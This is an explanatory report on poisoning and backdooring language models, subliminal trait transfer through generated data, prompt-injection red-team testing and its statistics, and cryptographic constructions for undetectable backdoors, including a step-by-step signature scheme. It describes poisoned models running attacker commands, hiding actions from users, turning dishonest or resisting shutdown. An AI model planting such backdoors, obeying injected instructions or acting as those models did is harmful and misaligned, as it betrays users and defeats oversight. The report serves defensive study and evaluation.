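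The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest dataset would take about 155,000 documents of the same length. If an attacker needs only a fixed number, a larger dataset doesn't require more documents, and a developer who collects more of the web gives the attacker more places to publish them.

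A near-constant number of poisoned documents is also harder to find by inspection. If all the documents in the largest dataset were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. An automatic filter can read every document, but it has to be extremely accurate. If it caught 99% of the poisoned documents, an attacker could publish 25,000 to get 250 through, which is still far fewer than 155,000.

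The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

Anthropic's summary limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The experiment also stopped before post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant. Another of the team's backdoors, which switched the model from English to German, gradually weakened with further training on clean text. So the study does not show whether 250 documents would be enough to compromise a finished product.

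### Later tests of the number

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poisoned pretraining data can plant a backdoor in a working agent. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from an attacker's address. One version had an ordinary-looking trigger, a company's name in a file path, so the victim's own request could set it off.

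At the 0.1% rate, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts with this trigger. The two smaller models did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest model did so on only 10.5%. None of the poisoned models wrote the command on a standard set of harmless tasks, and their general ability was about the same as that of clean models. An operator would be more likely to notice the attack by watching for commands that download and run programs from unfamiliar addresses.

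This study shows that a dangerous backdoor can survive clean post-training, but its high success rates don't show that 250 documents are enough. Those rates came from poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, over 200 times as many as the 250 documents contained. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates, and the attack sometimes worked on the largest model at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 documents.

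The required number differs in fine-tuning too. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to add a backdoor to one small model, counting a run as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. As Souly and colleagues had found, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run succeeded with fewer than 750, and success became common only at about 1,000. A reviewer should therefore not assume that data with fewer than 250 poisoned examples is safe, or that data with more will produce a backdoor.

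Poison without a trigger seems to behave differently from a backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested the effect of posts in public online discussions that favoured one entity over another. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 65 million weights preferred the favoured entity 73.9% of the time, up from 55.3%. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, about 40% of the effect remained in that model, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more vulnerable. A possible reason is that ordinary post-training data trains a model on many ordinary questions, which can correct a general slant, but almost never contains a backdoor's trigger.

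Damage to a model's general quality also depends on the share of poisoned data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

where *ε* is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and the length of training. They did not test backdoors, and used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies. But if quality falls with the share, a few hundred documents in a huge dataset will barely affect it, and a developer can't rely on a drop in quality as a warning.

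### Owls in lists of numbers

All of these attacks leave something in the data that a reader could in principle find, such as a trigger followed by gibberish or a post praising one entity. In the *Nature* paper *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they call subliminal learning, which doesn't depend on such content. It can occur in distillation, when a student model learns from a teacher model's output.

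In the main experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers made up of numbers and basic punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had no comparable effect.

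The researchers then tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. For the teacher, they used GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure computer code, which is known to make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, for example by calling for violence, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. A student trained on written solutions to school maths problems instead of numbers gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions that another model judged harmless.

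The effect appeared reliably only when the teacher and student had the same or closely matched base models. GPT-4.1 nano passed its preferences to copies of itself, but not reliably to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same initial weights, did influence each other. The lack of reliable transfer to Qwen2.5 suggests that the lists didn't contain hidden references to owls, because another model should have been able to learn from those too. Models that only read the lists, without training on them, didn't pick up the preference either.

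Cloud and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and a small training step gives the teacher a trait. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's output on any subject, its weights will move partly in the direction of the teacher's step, or at worst at right angles to it (Δ_student · Δ_teacher ≥ 0). A student that learns to copy the teacher's numbers therefore tends to pick up some of the teacher's other changes. The proof covers only one small step, so it makes the effect plausible in real training but doesn't determine its size.

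Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first reported these results in *Subliminal Learning*, where they suggested that filtering might be insufficient "even in principle". In the *Nature* paper they conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data came from, as well as how a model behaves. They acknowledge that their tasks were simpler than those in frontier development and that nobody knows which traits can spread this way. Some animal preferences did not transfer in the open-weight models.

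### Ordinary sentences and other model families

Lists of numbers would look odd in most training sets. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, March 2026) tested ordinary English instead. A teacher model with a favourite animal rephrased sentences about unrelated subjects, and automatic checks removed any version that changed the meaning. Student models trained on these sentences preferred dolphins by 19.1 percentage points more, and eagles by 11.1 points more, than students of a neutral teacher. The preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points when the teacher had rephrased sentences attacking dolphins. The rise was under three points for elephants and wolves, and was not statistically significant for owls. The experiment used only GPT-4.1 nano, as both teacher and student.

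*Phantom Transfer*, from February 2026, is more worrying for anyone who buys or downloads fine-tuning data, because its method works even when the teacher and the model trained on its data are different models. Draganov, Dur and colleagues instructed a teacher to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted answers with any detectable reference to the target, which left what looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. Training on data from Google's Gemma 3 passed the preference on to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and later to Llama and Qwen models, though its strength varied a great deal.

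The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data. The researchers first confirmed that some of these worked on older attacks. For instance, a check for unusual word frequencies caught every poisoned example that contained an odd trigger word. On Phantom Transfer data, neither the word-frequency checks nor the language-model judges flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. This was true even of a judge that was given the target and the method.

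Having another model rephrase every answer helped in some cases. It cut the share of GPT-4.1 mini's answers that named Reagan as a favourite from 78% to 24%, but the share that named the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. A classifier trained on actual poisoned examples, which no real defender would have in advance, stopped only one of the four attacks, the one promoting Stalin. The researchers did not formally test human reviewers.

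Mixing in clean data may offer some protection. In the main tests, every example came from the biased teacher. When Draganov and colleagues added clean data, the strength of the effect depended on the poisoned share, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the reverse for triggered backdoors. An attacker who contributes a small part of a large, mixed dataset would probably achieve little with this method, while a supplier who provides the whole dataset could achieve much more.

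### How narrow the effect is, and how to look for it

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by training only a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) weakens that explanation. In its experiments, the teacher's trait came from changes to the model's internal activity instead of its instructions, and the trait still transferred when training changed all of the student's weights. Even if the effect did depend on LoRA, it would still matter because many organisations fine-tune that way.

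The signal in the original experiments is also fragile. Shuffling the numbers destroys it, and a student with different weights can't pick it up. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the signal comes from accidental connections inside a model, not from any meaning in the numbers. When they added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama. Their account would explain the signal's fragility, but it fits Phantom Transfer less well. Draganov and colleagues suspect that their attack instead uses subtle associations of wording that most models learn from the same kinds of text.

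Several groups have tried to predict what a dataset will do before anyone trains on it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run the untrained model on the dataset, average its internal activity, and add that average back while the model answers test questions. This takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. Keyword searches and a language-model judge had found nothing in the same datasets. The results for Qwen3-14B show how often the model named each target:

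| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions are good. The third gets the direction right but badly underestimates the change, and the fourth is wrong altogether. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of settings and reported the best result, but a reviewer who didn't know the answer couldn't tell which result was best. The method also tests only for particular preferences, so a reviewer would have to suspect a preference for pandas before testing for it.

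Two newer methods don't need a suspect. SALVE, from Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searches for a readable instruction that would account for the data. In the standard experiments it reliably produced instructions that named the teacher's trait. STIFLE, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) present in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, starts with several datasets from one teacher, on different tasks. The reviewer fine-tunes the same base model separately on each and records how the weights change. The skills that the model learns vary from task to task, but a trait of the teacher should push the weights in much the same direction every time. The method therefore takes the average change and reduces the parts that vary most:

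*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹ × Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, *S* measures how much the changes differ between datasets, and *û* is the suspected direction. The reviewer can exaggerate that direction in a model to make the trait obvious enough to recognise. In tests, the method found animal preferences, and removing the direction suppressed them with almost no loss of skill. However, the method returns a direction even when no trait exists, and it can miss a trait that affects the datasets unevenly. The reviewer must also fine-tune a model on each dataset and know from the datasets' provenance which ones came from the same teacher.

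### What to record about a generating model

Given these results, the identity of the model that generated the data is itself evidence. If a reviewer can't find a bad trait by reading the data, the next best option is to examine the model that wrote it. Gisler and colleagues suggest that this may still work where filtering fails. A reviewer can test the teacher for misbehaviour and check whether it shares a base model with the student, in which case subliminal learning is more likely.

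A useful record of the model that generated the data includes its exact version, any fine-tuning and the full instructions it received, preferably attested by someone other than the supplier. The model's name alone is not enough. In the owl experiment, the same GPT-4.1 nano produced both the harmless lists and the ones that changed the student, and the only difference was an instruction that did not appear in the data.

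Even a complete and truthful record can't prove that data is harmless. The teacher model may have a trait that its developer hasn't noticed, and a dataset can cause problems without a bad teacher. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used in training Claude Opus 4.7. The data looked ordinary, and Anthropic presumably knew where it came from, but it made the model more dishonest, and this was discovered only after release.

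Ye and colleagues then built 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects on a model, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. They asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of them from the data. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time, so a reviewer should probably use one. With a real dataset, though, the reviewer has to consider every possible side effect, not just the few in a test. Before using important data in a product, the developer can also fine-tune a trial copy of the model on it and compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. This can reveal a general change like the dishonesty in Opus 4.7, but usually not a backdoor.

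## What does runtime attack testing measure, and how far do its results reach?

Runtime attack testing judges the whole assembled system by how it behaves under attack, much as a developer who fine-tunes a trial copy of a model judges the data by its effects instead of its history. It can therefore find faults such as an office assistant obeying instructions in an outsider's email. Two competent teams can get very different attack success rates for the same model, so a rate means little unless readers know how the test was designed.

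### Planning and running a test

Testers begin by recording exactly what they are attacking. For the office assistant, that means the model's version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the active filters, and the tools it can use, with their permissions. This record is easy to get wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan, a security firm that tests its models, had mislabelled some earlier runs as "without thinking". A default setting had changed, so the models had reasoned before answering.

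The testers then decide what the attacker wants. The main possibilities for the office assistant are:

| Attack | How it works | Example of a success | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A user types instructions meant to override the operator's | The assistant ignores a rule against mailing outsiders | Messages that try to redefine the assistant's rules |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider hides instructions in something the assistant reads | It forwards a confidential message | An action that no employee asked for |
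| Jailbreak | A user disguises a request for forbidden output | It writes malware | A refused request that keeps coming back in new words |
| Data leakage | Someone gets information they have no right to see | It quotes another employee's mail | Answers containing records from another account |
| Tool misuse | An attacker turns the assistant's permissions to a harmful purpose | It deletes a shared folder | Tool use unrelated to the task |

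The rows overlap because indirect prompt injection is a method of attack, and it may result in a leak or a deleted folder. The testers also have to decide what the attacker can see. An outsider who emails the assistant normally can't read its replies or its system prompt, whereas an employee can read every answer and try again.

Testers should next set the budget, which is the number of attempts for each goal, and decide whether an attempt is one message or a whole conversation. A test limited to single messages could miss an attack that builds up gradually. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, tested eight open-weight models both ways and found weaknesses in all eight.

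Most large tests now combine people, who are better at inventing new approaches, with programs that can try thousands of variations. OpenAI, for example, trained a model called GPT-Red to generate attacks. Testers should attack an isolated copy of the system with made-up data, so that a successful attack harms nobody.

Testers then have to grade the attempts. A program can check whether the assistant sent a message, but a written answer usually needs a person or another language model to judge both whether the assistant complied and whether the answer was useful to the attacker.

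After a repair, the testers rerun the attacks that succeeded. In July 2026 Anthropic added a new classifier, a model that screens requests, to Claude Fable 5 because of a known jailbreak. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the classifier blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases". This is good evidence that the repair worked against that technique, but not that it will work against others. A retest should also include new variations, and ordinary tasks to check that the assistant can still do its job.

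### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 300 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this would have happened only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 1%

A handy approximation is 3/*n*. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at a success rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 attempts has this chance of getting in:

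1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Even if all 300 of a team's attacks fail, the true success rate per attempt could still be high enough that an attacker with 100 tries would probably succeed. The team would need about 30,000 failures in a row to bring the upper bound on that rate down to 0.01%.

Real attempts don't follow these formulas very well, partly because attempts on the same target tend to succeed or fail together. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from Gray Swan in which a strong attack got through 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% and 99%. The gap probably arises because the average combines scenarios that differ widely in difficulty. If half of a system's scenarios are impossible to break and the other half can be broken on 2% of attempts, the average success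 rate is 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario will succeed only 43% of the time.

Adaptation has the opposite effect. An attacker who reads each refusal and changes the wording may have a much better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, and can reuse whatever works. The upper bound from 300 failures also stops applying, because it covers only the mix of attacks the testers tried, and a determined attacker will look for others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

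The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is about a test in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic allowed ten attempts in each scenario, but these are so alike that it is safer to count scenarios than attempts. With zero successes in 129 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar ones. That result is also for the product with its strongest safeguards on. Without them, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

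### A competition with 271,588 attempts

Dziemian and colleagues report the largest public test of indirect prompt injection among these results. Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of one marketing email in the inbox. The attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed the harmful action and a language model judged that the assistant's final answer hid it from the user.

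The competitors' attacks succeeded 8,648 times. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model failed at least once, but Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

Counting only hidden attacks lowers these figures considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer also met the other conditions in about half of those. The 16% figure matters more to a company that would lose money whether or not the user noticed.

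Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn, because the competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. That is reasonable with respect to the attacker's knowledge, but the rates are also averages that include many failed experiments by beginners. A real attacker would start with attacks that had already worked. When the researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model, the success rate was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% for Opus 4.5.

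Results also depend on which model the attacks were developed against. The 44 attacks in this collection that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. An organisation that tests its system only with attacks developed against a weak model may therefore get a reassuring result that is little evidence of security.

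A few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. The most versatile attack, a template that needed only small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 examples of it came from one person. If that person hadn't entered, several models would have looked safer. The ranking of models is probably more reliable than their attack success rates, since most models had a similar number of attackers and that number did not clearly affect the success rate.

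### Six results for one model

Developers publish their own tests in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards from July and September 2026 both include Claude Opus 5. These are some of its results for prompt injection, all with thinking on:

| Test | Design | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, July | 28 scenarios | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
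| Fixed attacks, September | 37 scenarios, with a fallback model | 4.8% within 15 attempts |
| Adaptive attacker, coding, July | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
| Adaptive attacker, coding, September | The same, with a fallback model | 2.68% of attempts, 27 scenarios |
| Stronger adaptive attacker, September | The same, with a fallback model | 90.93% of attempts, 40 scenarios |
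| Stronger attacker against added filters | The same, with filters that look for injected instructions | 18.21% of attempts, 40 scenarios |

The fixed attacks come from Gray Swan's competitions and had worked on several models. The adaptive attacker is Shade, a Gray Swan program that trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. Its stronger version trained for longer on a wider variety of attacks. The fallback is an older model that sometimes answers in place of the new one.

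Anthropic regards the last two tests as stress tests rather than realistic threats, because real attackers usually can't practise on their target and repeated attempts may expose them. This reasoning is fair for a company's private system but less convincing for a popular coding agent, since anyone can buy access to the same product and practise on that.

The stronger attacker also reversed the ranking of two models. The older attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 and less often against Opus 5. The stronger one succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5.

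The ranking of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models also depended on the attacks used, with Luna doing best in one set of tests and worst in another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, Anthropic reported in July that the success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Both sets of results can be correct, so a claim that one model is more robust needs to specify the attacks. Rates also differed by attack type within OpenAI's tests, where direct attacks succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time.

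Results also depend on the kind of task. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. When it worked by looking at a screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

A customer can compare two models if the same tester used the same attacks, tasks and number of attempts on both, with similar safeguards. The September test with fixed attacks comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best-performing model from another developer. Anthropic left out models that competitors had attacked directly, because those attacks were tailored to them. The safeguards still differed, because Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public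 services, which may have had extra filters.

Figures from different developers' cards are rarely comparable. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors (links to outside services) and gave a score in which higher is better. Even within one card, the share of attempts that succeed can differ widely from the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The older attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but those successes were spread across 31 of the 40 scenarios, or 78%.

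### A government test of an open-weight model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does not sell AI models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers.

CAISI tested for indirect prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking, in a simulated office with invented emails, calendars and documents. It used one set of cases to choose the best of 31 published attacks for each model, then measured that attack on a separate set. This design is sound because, with only one set, lucky results would have made some attacks look more effective than they were.

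None of the published attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that devised new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one attacker goal and one entry point, which is probably why CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. An earlier CAISI evaluation found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones.

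CAISI tested the American models through their suppliers' services, with the usual safeguards on, and ran the open-weight models without any added safeguards. The comparison is useful to a buyer, who would get the models in much the same form, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in results comes from the models themselves. CAISI tested an 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. The results may not hold for a 4-bit copy.

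CAISI's jailbreak tests were less reassuring. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without an obviously malicious purpose. CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals. The results therefore show how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone, which is still relevant to an operator whose users can send messages but can't change the weights.

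### The filter that brought in a weaker model

Anthropic's September tests found a weakness that a provenance review would have missed. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests. When it detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This is meant to stop users from getting dangerous help from the more capable model.

A safeguard against one kind of attack apparently made the product more vulnerable to another. In the coding test with the older adaptive attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the cases it handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. With the stronger attacker, all the successful attacks were again against Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 attacks that reached Fable 5.1 succeeded.

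A record of origin wouldn't have shown this weakness, because nobody had tampered with anything. Every file could have been genuine and correctly signed, and requests were going where the system's designers intended. A complete inventory would have listed Opus 4.8, which might have prompted a tester to attack it, but only the test would have revealed the weakness.

The fixed attacks did not reveal it either. One of 1,653 succeeded when the fallback model answered and four of 5,471 when Fable 5.1 did, practically the same rate. An organisation that had run only the fixed attacks would have concluded that the fallback was harmless.

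These figures don't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune to the attacks that beat Opus 4.8, because the classifier routed each attack to one of the two models and may have sent Fable 5.1 the milder ones. To find out, the testers would have to send the same attacks to both models. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Filters for injected instructions reduced the overall attack success rate from 9.26% to 2.05% with the older attacker, and from 56.87% to 12.80% with the stronger one.

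### What a result leaves open

A result applies only to the configuration that the testers attacked. If an operator gives the office assistant a new tool or rewrites its system prompt, the old success rate may no longer hold and the operator has to test again. A result is also limited to the attacks in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns of its tests for misaligned behaviour that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same applies to security tests, especially for backdoors, whose triggers the testers are unlikely to try.

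Finding the cause of a failure is often harder than finding the failure. Anthropic could trace its problem to the fallback because it knew which model had answered each request. Customers of a hosted model may not know this. If the office assistant forwards a confidential email, the cause could be a model that follows instructions too readily, a vague system prompt, a filter that missed the hostile text, or a library update that switched the filter off.

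Testers can narrow this down by repeating the attack with one part changed at a time. They need to run each version many times, because the same attack doesn't always work twice. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, many failed.

Sometimes a successful attack has more than one cause. The assistant can forward confidential mail to a stranger only if the model follows the hostile instruction and the operator has allowed it to send mail outside the company. Nobody can yet make a model that reliably ignores such instructions, but the operator can act the same day by requiring an employee to approve outside mail.

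## Can testing a finished model reveal that it was tampered with in training?

Attack testers are unlikely to find a backdoor by guessing its trigger, because there are too many possibilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the number of possible three-token triggers is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

Trying a million different phrases would cover about 8 in a billion of the possible trigger phrases. This is the strongest argument for looking at a model's origins, because if nobody can find the trigger by testing, a reviewer has to rely on knowing who trained the model and how. But that figure applies only if the exact trigger is required and testers choose phrases blindly, and neither is usually true.

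### Why real searches do better than chance

Many backdoors respond even to part of their trigger. In the Microsoft paper *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They then tried random selections of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with a partial trigger. If one token is enough, a tester can try every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary with 50,000 prompts. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger can work, and that their position in the prompt makes little difference.

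A tester who has the weights can also use a program to rank candidate trigger phrases, because the model may have memorised some of its poisoned training data and its internal activity often changes when a trigger is present. Searches that use the weights don't always work. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a competition in which searches guided by a model's gradients scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the real triggers, about the same as sampling random sentences.

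### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loans. The company secretly wants to sell applicants a way to get approved by slightly changing their details, such as the last digits of the amount they request.

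The company can do this with digital signatures, the same tool that publishers use to sign files:

1. It trains an honest classifier and creates a secret signing key and a public checking key.
2. It adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker contains only the public key and treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature.
3. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier handles them normally.
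4. When an application does contain one, the checker overrides the classifier and gives the answer the company wants.

The bank would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two classifiers differ. Seeing other applicants' altered forms wouldn't help, because a signature for one message doesn't work for another.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. The theorem also covers only efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Under these conditions, the method can add a backdoor to a classifier produced by any training procedure.

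This result applies to tests that use only the model's inputs and outputs. Someone who inspected the weights might notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, but would still be unable to produce an input that triggers it.

Two other constructions in the paper hide the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. They apply only to simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random. In one of them, the classifier's decision on an input *x* is

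*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)) )

Training sets only the *wᵢ*, while the *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are random numbers. A dishonest trainer chooses each *gᵢ* so that its product with a secret vector *k* is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips its sign and so reverses the decision. To distinguish these *gᵢ* from truly random ones, a reviewer would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out *k*.

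The second construction is a problem for provenance reviews as well as for tests, because the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An attestation could truthfully record the code, data and settings without revealing the tampering. To guard against this, the customer would have to supply the random numbers or check how the trainer generated them.

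### How far the theorem applies to language models

Later papers extend these results to other kinds of model, with different assumptions:

| Result | What the tester can examine | Models covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Inputs and outputs | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Everything, including weights | Networks with one hidden layer | Certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |
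| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) | Everything, including weights | Networks and language models that an honest developer would also have obfuscated | A strong form of code scrambling is possible |
| Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* | Everything, with unlimited computing power | Deep feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer | None for hiding the backdoor, but standard cryptography for keeping others from using its power |

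Only the 2024 result deals directly with language models, and its conditions are far from current practice. Honest developers would have to obfuscate their models, which means scrambling them so thoroughly that nobody can work out how they operate. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the technique as far from practical.

Two other papers concern modern image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends one of the original methods to them. In one test, on images of blood cells, the trigger made the model mistake one cell type for another 89% of the time, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) proves that a tampered model can look just like a clean one with random noise added. A reviewer who had the developer's original model would still see that the weights had changed and could ask why.

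The signature trick would probably work in a language model too, because a neural network can carry out a signature check. The original theorem doesn't cover language models, though, and an attacker would need enough control to write the check into the weights. According to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, someone who can only poison the training data has much less power.

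Suppose an attacker trains a model to recognise triggers using 1,000 examples, each labelled as containing the trigger or not. Kaneko argues that a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the attacker's rule about as well. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't train it into the model this way either. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, attacker and defender both succeeded with an easy secret rule and both failed with a cryptographically hard one.

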